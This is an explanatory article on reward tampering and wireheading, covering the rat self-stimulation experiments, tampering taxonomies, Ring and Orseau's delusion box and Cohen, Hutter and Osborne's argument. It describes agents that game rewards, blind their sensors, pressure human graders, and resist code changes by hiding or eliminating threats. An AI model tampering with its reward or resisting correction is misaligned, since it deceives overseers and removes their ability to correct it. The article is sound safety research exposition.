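# Reward tampering and wireheading: why an advanced agent might seize control of its own reward

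## What reward is, and the ways an agent can interfere with it

Reward tampering occurs when an artificial agent interferes with the process that produces its reward, instead of doing the work its designers meant the reward to encourage. Wireheading is an older name for much the same thing. The problem arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical score called a reward, and adjusts its behavior to raise that score. The designers use the score to stand for a task they care about, but there may be ways to raise it without doing the task. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced agent would use such a method and take power to protect it.

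### Actions, rewards and horizons

In the *Introduction* to their textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) describe reinforcement learning as learning what to do to maximize a numerical reward signal. Nobody tells the learner which actions are right, so it has to find out by trying them. At each step, the agent receives an observation of its environment and chooses an action. One step later, it receives a reward, which is a single number, and the next observation. A robot that collects empty soda cans might get +1 for each can and a large negative number if its battery runs out.

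What the agent maximizes is the total over time, or rather the expected total, since the results of actions are uncertain. For a game of chess the total is a plain sum over the game. For a job with no natural end the sum could be infinite, so designers usually discount: they multiply each reward by a factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. The total becomes

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

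With γ at 0 the agent counts only the next reward. As γ approaches 1, distant rewards weigh almost as much as near ones.

The horizon is how far into the future rewards still count. Designers can set a hard cutoff, after which rewards don't affect the agent's choice. Discounting gives no cutoff, but Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, defines an "effective horizon", the number of steps needed to cover all but a small fraction ε of the total weight. It equals log ε / log γ, rounded up. For ε of 1%, that is 44 steps when γ is 0.9, 459 when γ is 0.99, and 4,603 when γ is 0.999. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) states that if every reward lies between 0 and 1, and the total is on the same scale, ignoring everything past the effective horizon changes the total by at most ε.

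The horizon matters for tampering because interference usually means giving up some reward at the start. Suppose honest work earns 0.5 per step, but the agent could spend k steps earning nothing while it breaks into the computer that keeps score, then earn 1 per step forever. The break-in earns more discounted reward than honest work if γ^k is above 0.5. An agent with γ of 0.9 would therefore accept at most 6 steps of preparation, one with 0.99 would accept 68, and one with 0.999 would accept 692. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists another common objective, the long-run average reward per step, which would make the break-in worth any finite delay.

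Agents can pursue total reward in two broad ways. A model-free learner adjusts its policy, the rule that maps situations to actions, by trial and error, shifting away from actions that are followed by low reward. A model-based learner also builds a model of the environment that predicts the next situation and reward, and uses it to compare courses of action before trying them. Many systems do some of both. The difference matters a lot for tampering, because a pure trial-and-error learner can adopt a way of tampering only after stumbling on it and collecting the reward, whereas a planner with a good enough model could work out in advance that a certain cable carries the score.

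### The reward has to come from somewhere

In the textbook picture, the environment supplies the reward. Sutton and Barto's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats the reward computation as external to the agent, even if it physically happens inside the robot's body, because it defines the agent's task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". This is a sensible way to pose a learning problem, but it also assumes something about the hardware that the mathematics doesn't guarantee for any particular machine.

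Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) point out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that even the score in a board game is the output of a sensor or a set of transistors, which an agent that can act broadly enough could reach and use to assign itself a high score. A person's judgment also reaches the learning program through physical steps. The person looks at a screen and presses a key, and a wire carries the signal to a memory location that the program reads.

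Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call the system that determines an agent's reward the reward process. It typically contains a reward function (a program that turns information about the world into a number), a mechanism that gathers sensor data for the program, and often a way for the user to update it. They distinguish the observed reward, which reaches the agent, from the intended reward, which would encourage the intended task. An agent has an "instrumental goal" to bring about an event if it can do so and the event would raise its observed reward. Using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of what can affect what, they conclude that a standard reinforcement learner may have an instrumental goal to tamper. One exception they give is a reward function that already gives the maximum reward in every state,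 because the agent would gain nothing by changing it.

All this assumes that the agent acts in the same world where its reward is computed. Running the agent in a simulation keeps it away from that computation only if the software has no bugs it can exploit. Some versions of a Super Mario game contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and Everitt and colleagues point out that a capable agent could use it to set the score directly.

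### Where the word comes from

The word "wireheading" evokes an experiment on rats. In the early 1950s James Olds, then a postdoctoral researcher at McGill University, was putting electrodes into rats' brains to study a region that controls sleep. *James Olds*, a biographical memoir (Thompson, 1999), recounts that one electrode missed its target, and the rat kept returning to the corner of the box where it had received a mild shock to the brain. Olds then put the hungry rat on a T-shaped platform with food at the end of both arms and stimulated its brain halfway down one of them. The rat learned to go to that spot and stopped there without ever going on to the food. Olds and Peter Milner, a graduate student who had taught him the surgical technique, reported the effect in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954).

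Later experiments let the rats stimulate themselves by stepping on a pedal. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, recorded rates as high as 7,000 presses an hour. Well-fed rats crossed an electrified grid to reach the pedal, and endured far more painful shocks than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would endure for a meal. One animal pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. This persistence depended on where the electrode was, which popular retellings tend to leave out. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus continued until they were physically exhausted. Rats with electrodes farther forward slowed down. One of them pressed 1,000 times in a daily one-hour session, but only about 1,000 times in total when it had the pedal for a full day.

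The experimenters implanted the wire and put the pedal where a rat would step on it about 25 times in the first hour just by looking out of the box's only opening. The experiments support only the claim that a trial-and-error learner that comes across a direct route to reward may keep using it at the expense of everything the reward is normally for. Because the rats did not have to search for that route, the experiments are not evidence about whether a learner would look for one.

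The word "wirehead" came from science fiction. In Larry Niven's novella "Death by Ecstasy" (1969) and related stories, a wirehead is a person with an implant that feeds current to the brain's pleasure center, and wireheads usually die because they neglect their basic needs. Computer hackers used the same word, probably borrowed from the fiction, for a hardware enthusiast, according to the Jargon File, a glossary of their slang. Writers on AI applied Niven's meaning to machines that interfere with their own reward.

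### Four things a cleaning robot might do

Reward hacking, the broadest term, covers any way of getting high reward that the designers did not intend, including ways that leave the reward process untouched. Reward tampering is the narrower case in which the agent changes the reward process so that it reports more reward than the agent's performance on the intended task warrants. Wireheading is often a synonym for tampering, though some authors use it only for direct interference with the reward function or its output.

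Amodei and colleagues illustrate many of these problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office. Suppose the robot has a reward process with several parts. A ceiling camera photographs the floor, and a program counts the dirt in the picture and gives the robot more reward the less it finds. A member of staff also grades some of the pictures, and the program learns from those grades what counts as dirt.

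The robot could push the dirt into a corner that the camera does not cover. The camera, program and grader would all still work as before, but the robot would have exploited the gap between "no dirt in the picture" and "no dirt in the office". This is reward hacking without tampering, which many authors call gaming.

It could instead cover the lens, or tape a photograph of a clean floor in front of it. The program still runs as written, but on false information. Everitt and colleagues call this tampering with the reward function's input, and define it as changing the relationship between the observations and the features of the world that matter for the task, beyond the range of variation the designers intended. Their definition suggests a rough test, which is to drop some new dirt in the middle of the floor. The dirt will show up in the picture if the robot has only used the blind corner,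 but not if it has taped a photograph over the lens.

If a robot steers by the same camera that determines its reward, it has a reason not to cover the lens, because it would no longer be able to see. If the reward comes from a separate camera, that reason disappears, and Everitt and colleagues conclude that the net incentive to tamper is stronger.

A third option is to tamper with the reward function itself by getting into the computer and editing the scoring program so that it always gives the maximum reward.

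Finally, the robot could flatter or threaten the grader until the grades go up. When the grades train the scoring program, this is called feedback tampering. Everitt and colleagues treat it as a kind of reward-function tampering because it changes the program through its training data. As a possible current example, they mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotional states to get more "likes". If that is true, and if the intended task is to serve useful content, such systems already tamper with their reward process.

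Authors draw the lines in different places, as the two main classifications show when applied to the same robot.

| What the robot does | Everitt and colleagues | Amodei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes dirt into the blind corner | Gaming, not tampering | Reward hacking, from a goal the robot only partly observes |
| Covers the lens | Input tampering | Reward hacking, from a goal the robot only partly observes |
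| Edits the scoring program | Reward-function tampering | Reward hacking of the kind "often called 'wireheading'" |
| Pressures the grader | Feedback tampering, a kind of reward-function tampering | An especially worrying case of wireheading |

Usage can be inconsistent even within a single paper. Everitt and colleagues first say that reward tampering excludes gaming, but later describe input tampering as a type of gaming.

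Usage in 2026 is looser still. *HARVE* (2026), which concerns models trained to score text, applies "reward hacking" to answers that score highly through invented sources, legal padding or agreement with the user, without interfering with the scoring mechanism. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts a coding agent as reward hacking if it writes the expected answers into its program, but not if it only reads the file of test cases. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) uses "reward and measurement tampering" for any exploitation of the feedback channel that yields illusory gains, such as switching off checks in test code or falsifying metrics. Counts of "reward hacking" in different papers may therefore not be comparable.

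### What a better-written reward can fix

Rewriting the reward helps most against gaming. Suppose the designers notice that a robot which cleans well uses a lot of bleach, so they reward it for the amount of bleach it uses. The robot may then pour bleach down the drain. Rewarding it for clean floors instead removes that incentive. Rewarding it for each mess it cleans up gives it a reason to make messes, and again a different rule would do better. A second camera would cover the blind corner, or the designers could deduct reward for any dirt found in a later inspection.

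Covering the lens is harder to deal with. The designers can add a rule that a black picture earns nothing, but the robot can get around it with a photograph of a clean floor. Capping the reward does not help, because the robot can collect the capped amount without cleaning, as Amodei and colleagues note of a robot that closes its eyes. A complete solution exists in principle. Everitt and colleagues observe that a reward function with access to the full history of actions and observations could reward the robot only for as long as it has followed one particular policy that reliably does the job. Taping up a photograph would then earn nothing. But, as they acknowledge, anyone able to write down that policy could install it directly and skip the training. A usable reward has to depend on whether the office is clean without prescribing every move, which is difficult when the robot can influence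 what the camera records.

No rewriting of this sort keeps the agent from editing the scoring program. Any penalty for editing is part of the program that the edit replaces, so it has no effect once the new version is running. The history-based reward fails for the same reason. Security measures can help. Amodei and colleagues suggest formal verification and a sandbox that isolates the agent from its reward signal, though they do not expect such measures to catch every bug. Designers can also change how the agent uses its reward function when it plans, rather than changing the function itself.

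A better formula also can't stop the robot from pressuring the grader if the formula still depends on the grades, because a grade from a frightened person reaches the program in the same form as an honest one. The designers could add a penalty for threats, but the robot could also interfere with whatever sensor detects them. Amodei and colleagues also suggest training the reward function beforehand and then keeping it fixed, so that the robot has no grader to pressure. The reward function then can no longer learn from anyone, including a grader who notices that it is wrong.

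## Agents that can rewrite their own perceptions: the delusion box

An agent that controls the inputs to its reward function controls its reward, even if the function itself is fixed. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines four idealized agents that have complete control over what reaches them from the world. It concludes that three of them would use that control, including two that receive no reward signal.

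### The agent behind the argument

Ring and Orseau start from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI treats every computer program that could be producing its observations as a hypothesis about the world. It discards the programs that contradict what it has seen so far and weights the rest by length, so that a program one bit longer counts half as much. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over the remaining programs using these weights. AIXI is not computable, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, so no real machine could run it.

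An agent as idealized as AIXI is useful to study because, if it tampers, neither bad planning nor a lack of computing power can explain why.

Ring and Orseau keep AIXI's planning method but change its goal. Each of their agents has a utility function, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to any history of actions and observations, and a horizon function, which sets how much each future step counts. The agents differ only in these two functions. For each action, an agent calculates the expected sum of weighted utilities, assuming it will choose the best action at every later step. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, points out that the argument works for any prior probabilities, not just AIXI's particular weighting of programs.

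### How the box works

The delusion box sits between the agent and the rest of the world, which Ring and Orseau call the inner environment. It is a function d that takes each observation the inner environment sends out, oₑ, and turns it into the observation o that the agent receives:

o = d(oₑ)

The agent writes this function itself. Each of its actions has two parts, a program for the box and an ordinary action for the inner environment, so it can rewrite its observations while still acting in the world. At the start, d passes everything through unchanged. The inner environment has no access to the program.

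A photograph of a clean floor taped over the cleaning robot's camera is a simple delusion box that shows the same picture whatever the floor looks like. Ring and Orseau's box could also alter the live picture, for example by erasing only the dirt. They intend it to represent any shortcut a real agent might find, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

Unmodified AIXI can encounter a delusion box. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating him. The player could still find a button that changes the picture on the screen.

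The agent does not know in advance that its actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume that it has already explored and that it considers the box's existence as probable as the argument needs. They present their results as "statements" supported by "arguments", and give proofs only where they can. Hibbard remarks that the arguments look formal but are not complete proofs. Some of the arguments hold exactly under the stated assumptions, while others rest on what Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to do.

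### The reward maximizer

The first agent is an ordinary reinforcement learner. Its observation contains a reward between 0 and 1 and other information about the world, and its utility is the latest reward. It weights all rewards equally up to a fixed number of steps ahead and ignores any after that. The obvious program for the box replaces the reward with 1 and leaves the rest of the observation unchanged.

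How sure must the agent be that the box exists before it tries this? Let P be the probability it assigns to there being a box, and let r be the reward it expects if it does not use one. For simplicity, all rewards here are averages per step.

An agent that tries to use the delusion box gets 1 if the box exists and at least 0 if it doesn't. Trying is therefore worth at least P, the probability that the box exists.

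If the agent leaves the box alone and the box exists, it gets r. If there is no box, assume the best, which is that honest work earns the full 1. Not using the box is then worth at most

P·r + (1 − P)·1 = 1 − P(1 − r)

The agent therefore uses the box once P > 1 − P(1 − r). Moving the P terms to one side gives P(2 − r) > 1, or

P > 1/(2 − r)

The threshold is two thirds for an agent that averages a reward of 0.5 without the box, about 0.91 for one that averages 0.9, and about 0.99 for one that averages 0.99. A better-rewarded agent needs more confidence that the box exists because it has less to gain. The box can only raise its reward from r to 1, a gain of 1 − r, while the possible loss in this calculation is a full point per step if there is no box.

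Rewarding an agent well for honest work can therefore postpone tampering, but it rules it out only if the agent already gets the maximum reward. Everitt and colleagues make a matching exception for a reward function that gives the maximum in every state.

The bound is the latest point at which the agent would start trying the box. It may well start sooner, because both assumptions favor honest work. Suppose the agent expects to earn r from honest work whether or not there is a box. Trying the box is then worthwhile as soon as P exceeds r, even if a failed attempt earns nothing, so the agent that averages 0.5 needs P to exceed only 0.5. In Ring and Orseau's setup, a failed attempt might not lose the agent any reward, since it sends the box its program alongside an ordinary action. Any probability above zero would then be enough.

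Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a version of the result for an agent that is certain it can tamper. They assume that one action always yields an observed reward of 1, and that every honest action has an expected reward of at most r_task, which is less than 1. An agent that takes one honest step first can then collect at most 1 per step, which an agent that tampers from the start gets anyway. The tampering agent is therefore ahead by at least 1 − r_task because of the first step.

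The proof holds for any discount factor, so even an agent that cares only about its next reward would tamper. The break-in in the earlier example required preparatory steps that earned no reward, so it was worthwhile only for agents with a long enough horizon. Africa and Ting's result doesn't require a long horizon because they assume that the tampering action is available in every state, though in practice preparation could be the hardest part.

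### Would the agent find the box?

Hibbard writes that the agent can push P arbitrarily close to 1 by exploring, which is true, but AIXI-like agents don't always explore. *AIXIjs* (2017) describes a software demonstration in which simplified versions of AIXI search a grid for reward. In one run, the agent started out nearly certain that the squares next to it were traps, where it would lose 5 points a step forever. It would lose only 1 point a step by staying in the corner, so it stayed there for the entire simulation, even though there were no traps. An agent with similar beliefs about whatever part of the world contains the box would never learn that the box was there.

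The same software includes a grid with a tile that replaces every later reward with the largest number the program allows, roughly 10^16. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, added tiles that change the reward function, the observations, or the function that produces the observations. Their grids were 7 to 20 squares wide. Their agents had limited computing power and did not always notice the opportunity, but those that planned far enough ahead consistently took it.

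These simulations show that a working program with a long enough horizon behaves as the theory predicts. They provide little evidence about whether an agent would discover how to alter its perceptions, because these agents knew the layout of the grid from the start, apart from the location of the ordinary reward. The simulated prize of 10^16 would also be worth pursuing even if the chance of getting it were tiny, unlike the reward of 1 that Ring and Orseau's box can deliver.

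### Agents with no reward to tamper with

Ring and Orseau's second agent, the goal-seeking agent, has a goal instead of a reward signal. Its utility is 1 at the step where it reaches the goal and 0 at every other step, and it can reach the goal only once. Each step of delay halves the value of success, so the agent prefers to reach the goal quickly. The test for whether it has reached the goal uses only its observations, so removing the reward signal may not solve the problem.

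Suppose the goal is to see a tidy room. Say that the shortest sequence of observations that would satisfy the test takes n steps, and that honestly tidying the room takes L steps. Using the box to produce the right observations is worth at least P·2^(−n), and honest work is worth at most 2^(−L). The agent uses the box no later than when

P > 2^(n − L)

If the box saves only one step, the agent must think it more likely than not that the box exists, but a probability of one in a thousand is enough if it saves ten. Harder goals therefore make the box more tempting, which is a problem because people most want help with those goals. Under this argument, the agent has no reason to use the box when faking success takes as long as achieving it.

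The third agent tries to predict its next observation. Its utility is 1 when it predicts correctly and 0 when it doesn't, and it looks ahead over a fixed number of steps, as the reward maximizer does. It can predict as AIXI does, by weighting programs according to their length. A designer might hope that such an agent would study the world closely to predict it better.

Ring and Orseau's argument that the agent would use the box instead depends on how many mistakes it makes while learning. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining weight of hypotheses, so an agent that initially gives the true world a probability of p will make about −log₂ p mistakes before it learns to predict that world. A complicated world has a tiny starting probability, so learning it takes many mistakes. Learning only that the world contains a delusion box takes fewer, because many possible worlds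 contain one and their combined probability is larger than that of the true world. If the combined probability were 2^(−10) and that of the true world 2^(−1000), the agent would make about 10 mistakes learning about the box and about 1,000 learning the world in full.

Once worlds with a box make up more than half of the remaining weight, the agent can program the box to output something easy to predict, such as an endless string of zeros. It will then predict perfectly and learn nothing more about the world.

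But an agent that had already fully learned a deterministic world would make no further mistakes, so it would gain nothing from the box. The argument works because the agent is likely to learn about the box before it reaches that point. The fourth agent, which seeks knowledge, is the one exception, since it can't learn anything new from observations it has written for itself.

Whether this counts as wireheading depends partly on the definition. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, says that for the reward maximizer the box is a "precise analogy" to the self-stimulating rats. The other agents have no reward signal, so for them the box is an extrapolation of the idea. As a remedy, Hibbard proposes basing utility on the agent's learned model of the world rather than directly on its observations.

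### Why the reward maximizer is unlike a drug user

Ring and Orseau argue that a reward maximizer with a delusion box would not sink into a stupor, unlike the rats that pressed a pedal until they were exhausted or the fictional wireheads who neglected to eat. The box changes only the agent's reward signal. It lets all other information through and does not affect the agent's ability to reason. The agent could still watch what people were doing, predict what they would do next, and act on those predictions.

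The comparison fits the other two agents better. The goal-seeking agent has to replace its real observations with ones that satisfy its goal, and the prediction-seeking agent with ones that it can predict. Both blind themselves in the process, but the reward maximizer would not. A blinded agent would be useless, but it would also be poorly placed to stop anyone from turning it off.

### Something to lose

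Up to this point nothing could happen to the agents themselves, so they risked nothing by using the box. In the companion paper *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) let the environment read an agent's code and asked whether various agents would modify themselves to their own detriment. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, they let the environment change the code as well.

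The agent's program now sits inside the inner environment, and an infinitely fast computer outside the world runs it. At each step the agent produces a program for the box, an action, and a proposed next version of its own code. The environment sends back an observation and the code that will run next, which may differ from the version the agent proposed.

For comparison, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 while its code is the same as at the start and 0 otherwise. It explores only as far as exploring helps keep its code unchanged, so in some environments it stops exploring. Suppose the environment deletes the agent's code for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action, then restores it. The agent will eventually stop taking that action for good, so it won't find out if the action later becomes harmless.

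Ring and Orseau conclude that, under certain conditions, the optimal reward maximizer with a delusion box behaves exactly like this survival agent. While its original code is running, it sets the box to give a reward of 1 at every step. If the environment replaces the code, the reward drops to 0. These rewards match the survival agent's utility function, and both agents look equally far ahead, so they make the same choices.

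The argument relies on some special conditions. It allows only two programs, the original and a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box output 0. All the information from the inner environment, including the true reward, has to reach the agent through the part of the observation that the box does not change. The agent also has to be the optimal one, which already knows how its environment works.

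Limiting the agent to two programs matters most. If the environment could replace the original program with a different one that also kept the box set to 1, the reward maximizer would lose nothing, but the survival agent would resist the change. In general, the reward maximizer protects its own code only because its supply of reward depends on it. In many practical cases the two agents would still behave much the same, since people who interfere with a tampering agent would probably be trying to stop the tampering.

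The result also depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define an agent's death as the point after which it receives no observations and takes no actions. They prove that, for an AIXI-like agent, death is equivalent to getting a reward of 0 forever. If rewards are never negative, an agent that knows its environment avoids certain, immediate death whenever another action would lead to positive reward. If rewards are always negative, it seeks death. Subtracting 1 from every reward, which ordinarily makes no difference to a reinforcement learner, can therefore turn a self-preserving agent into a suicidal one. On a scale from −1 to 0, a delusion box could offer at best 0, the same as death, so the agent would have no reason to defend itself.

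This treatment of death arises because some of AIXI's hypotheses are programs that stop producing output, so its probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's probability of dying. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that complete ignorance about what comes next is an equally natural interpretation.

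Ring and Orseau also think it reasonable to assume that a reward maximizer that has to learn about its environment would behave much like the optimal one, and would match it in the limit. Martin and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this. They prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the course it is following falls toward 0 over time, regardless of the real danger, because it only gets evidence from steps it has survived. It may still believe that untried actions are deadly. Unlike the optimal survival agent, a learning agent could therefore become careless about familiar risks while remaining very wary of unfamiliar ones.

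The threat of alteration puts the other two agents in a harder position, because they need information about the world to stay safe, and using the box cuts it off. For the prediction-seeking agent, looking at the world also means making more prediction errors. The goal-seeking agent might give up the box and pursue its goal in the real world, unless that was too dangerous. Or it might first find a safe situation in which to use the box for long enough. Ring and Orseau suggest that it could do this by hiding, eliminating threats, or negotiating.

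## Why an agent cannot tell from its data what its reward is about

Ring and Orseau assumed that their agents already considered the delusion box probable enough to be worth trying. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) explain how an agent could come to take tampering seriously on its own. An agent learns what earns reward from the rewards it has received, and those rewards fit more than one explanation. It may be rewarded for putting the world in the state its designers want, or for whatever its sensors report. In the first half of their argument, they conclude that an advanced agent would test which explanation is right, and that the test would favor the sensors.

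### A box that shows how good the world is

The argument starts from a thought experiment that removes the usual difficulty of choosing a good reward. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen imagines a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which is always a correct measure of how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera points at the display, a character-recognition program reads the picture, and the computer passes the result to the agent as its reward. Nobody can give the agent the exact rules of the real world, as programmers can for chess, so it has to learn from experience how its actions affect the reward.

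Cohen argues that replacing reward with an instruction such as "make the world better" would require somebody to turn the instruction into a procedure for choosing actions. He had seen no convincing way to do this, though he doesn't think it impossible. Language models do follow written instructions, but developers train them partly on ratings of their answers, and collecting those ratings is itself a reward process.

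Cohen describes two hypotheses that explain the agent's record of actions, observations and rewards equally well. The distal model is that the reward equals the number on the box, and the proximal model is that it equals the number the camera sees. More generally, a distal model ties reward to the state of the world that the designers meant to measure, while a proximal model ties it to a later link in the reward process, closer to the agent's own computation. There are many proximal models, including one in which the reward equals the number that the character-recognition program sends down the wire. Cohen took the terms from the "problem of distal content" in philosophy, which asks why a thought about a tree is about the tree and not about the light or the nerve signals that the tree causes.

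As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, the two numbers have always matched, so both models have predicted every reward correctly. Bayes' rule gives the effect on the agent's beliefs:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the data under the distal model ÷ probability of the data under the proximal model)

The fraction in brackets is 1 no matter how long the record is, so an agent that starts out thinking the distal model is ten times as likely as the proximal one will still think so after a million rewards.

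Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, had identified the same ambiguity in a design meant to be safe. A human operator sits in a sealed room with the agent and types in its rewards. The rewards for that session are final by the time the operator leaves, so the agent appears to have no reason to influence the world outside. But the rewards are stored in a computer's memory, which someone could later alter. If nobody has tampered with the memory, the data fit both the hypothesis that the reward is what the operator gives and the hypothesis that it is what the computer has stored. Under the second hypothesis, the agent might try to trick the operator into starting something outside that would change the stored number. The paper concludes that a causal diagram in which the design looks safe does not guarantee a well-behaved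 agent, because the agent plans with the model it has learned, which may differ from the diagram.

### Treating the reward as evidence

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) shows that an agent can still go wrong if it treats its reward as evidence about what its designers want, instead of as the thing to maximize. In the paper's formal setting, every state of the world has a true reward, and a corruption function turns it into the reward that the agent observes. The two may be equal in most states. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so it observes the maximum reward there, although the true reward is low.

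The proof of their first theorem starts with any true reward function and replaces each reward r with 1 − r. It then changes the corruption function so that it undoes this swap before doing whatever it did before. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, but the best states in one are the worst in the other. If the designers rule nothing out in advance, every policy has a world in which it earns much less true reward than an agent that knows which world it is in. This worst-case shortfall is at least half the largest shortfall possible. The robot may suspect that the reward for standing in the shower is false, but it has just as much reason to suspect the reward for baking cakes.

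A second theorem assumes an easier problem, in which at most a few states give false rewards and high rewards are plentiful. It covers two agents, one that maximizes observed reward and one that maximizes its best estimate of true reward. For some sets of possible worlds, both can still come close to the maximum possible loss. The long-run loss per step reaches 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states in which corruption is possible, so with 100 such states it is 0.99 out of a maximum of 1. Even the second agent cannot find out which states give false rewards, so it settles on the state whose observed reward looks most promising, and that state may be corrupt.

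More varied information can help. An ordinary reinforcement learner observes a state's reward only while in that state, so the robot never gets evidence that the reward it observes in the shower is false. It could get that evidence somewhere else, from a supervisor's assessment or a story. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues prove that if at most q states distort what the agent learns, and it can learn about each state from more than 2q others or from one known to be safe, it can work out the true rewards. With one distorting state, learning from three states is enough, because at least two of them will give correct information. The designers still have to build in the assumption that most of these states are reliable. In the box-and-camera setup, every reward comes through the same camera, so the agent has no other source to compare it with.

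### Forming hypotheses about reward (assumption 1)

An agent that never thinks of the proximal model won't act on it. The argument therefore assumes that a sufficiently advanced agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from.

Cohen argues that an agent can't be very competent across varied tasks without this ability. For example, to do well at a long series of unfamiliar video games, playing each 50 times, an agent must use the first few plays of each game to guess what earns reward and check its guesses, so that it can exploit what it has found in the remaining plays. Much valuable work also involves finding out what counts as success. In *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a public statement about the article from the University of Oxford, Cohen adds that if people can think of the possible answers, a very advanced agent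 should be able to as well.

Cohen accepts that trial and error can produce good behavior on narrow tasks without any theory of why it is good. But Cohen argues that if someone repeatedly made random changes to a program and kept the versions that collected the most reward on a wide range of changing tasks, the surviving program would itself have to work out, as it went along, what it needed to accomplish.

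A theorem in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives this reply some support. It applies to agents that can pursue many different goals, each made up of a sequence of subgoals. Any such agent that succeeds often enough must contain a predictive model of its environment, however its developers trained it. The proof recovers this model from the agent's choices. When the agent must choose between two goals that exclude each other, its choice indicates which one it is more likely to achieve. Enough of these choices reveal how likely each action is to lead to each outcome.

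The recovered model becomes more accurate as the agent masters longer goals. If P is the true probability of an outcome, n the number of subgoals and δ the agent's maximum failure rate compared with a perfect agent, the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an outcome with a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 10%, the bound is about 0.075 with 101 subgoals and 0.0075 with 10,001. The bound is much weaker for rare outcomes. With 101 subgoals and a true probability of 0.001, the error could be nearly five times the probability, so the agent might know little about an occasional camera fault. The theorem also gives no useful bound for agents that handle only single-step goals. A second theorem shows that if an agent cares only about the immediate result of its first action, its choices give no useful information about how the environment works, even if the agent is optimal.

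Richens and colleagues assume that the agent can see the full state of its environment, but real-world agents see only a small part of it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partly hidden environments and shows that less general agents already contain enough information to reconstruct a model of the environment. These theorems make it plausible that a capable agent would know how cameras and pieces of paper behave. They don't show that it would apply this knowledge to its own reward, because somebody else specifies the goals in the theorems, and whether trained systems aim at reward at all is a separate dispute.

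### Valuing information (assumption 2)

The second assumption is that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty and takes account of the value of information, which is how much better it can expect to do by learning something before it chooses. Without this assumption, an agent could think of both models and still not try to find out which is right. The value can be tiny, as in Cohen's example where one hypothesis is a billion times as likely as the other and the agent cares only about its next five rewards. That agent should not bother with a test. If the hypotheses are comparably plausible and the agent will be acting for much longer, a test that sacrifices little reward is worth running.

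Models can count as "comparably plausible" even when their probabilities are quite unequal. In an invented example, the agent gives the proximal model a probability of only 0.01. Honest work earns 0.8 per step, and tampering would earn 1 per step if the proximal model is right. A test takes one step, in which the agent earns nothing, so it gives up the 0.8 it would have earned from honest work.

If the distal model turns out to be right, the agent goes back to work having lost 0.8. If the proximal model is right, the agent can collect an extra 0.2 in each of the N steps that remain. The test pays for itself, on average, when

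0.01 × 0.2 × N > 0.8

which means when N is more than 400. An agent that is 99% sure of the distal model should therefore still test it, provided that it has more than 400 steps ahead of it and nobody will interfere.

With a discount factor of γ, the steps after the test add up to γ/(1 − γ) undiscounted steps. This comes to 99 when γ is 0.99, which is too few to justify the test, and 999 when γ is 0.999, which is enough. The agent with γ of 0.99 would run the test only if it gave the proximal model a probability above about 4%.

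Many practical learners don't reason like this. They explore by occasionally taking a random action, which is unlikely to put a piece of paper in the right place. But Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter point out that random exploration fails in general environments, so a very capable agent would presumably need a better way to explore.

Present-day agents can also commit to one explanation without checking it. If an agent has learned to collect a star that was always at the right edge of the screen, it may keep running right after the star has moved. Cohen replies that a capable agent would try the more likely goal, see whether reward followed, and change course if it didn't. He expects agents that can't do this to be less useful. Some can't because they receive no reward after training, and the argument about the box and camera doesn't apply directly to them.

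Cohen does not regard the second assumption as a law of rational behavior, and has himself designed an agent that violates it. That agent considers a range of plausible models, judges each plan by the model in which that plan turns out worst, and asks a human mentor for help when every plan looks bad. He claims that ordinary progress in reinforcement learning will probably lead to agents that satisfy the assumption, unless someone deliberately builds one that does not. This is a prediction about what developers will do, so the mathematics can't establish it.

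### How much simpler is the intended explanation? (assumption 3)

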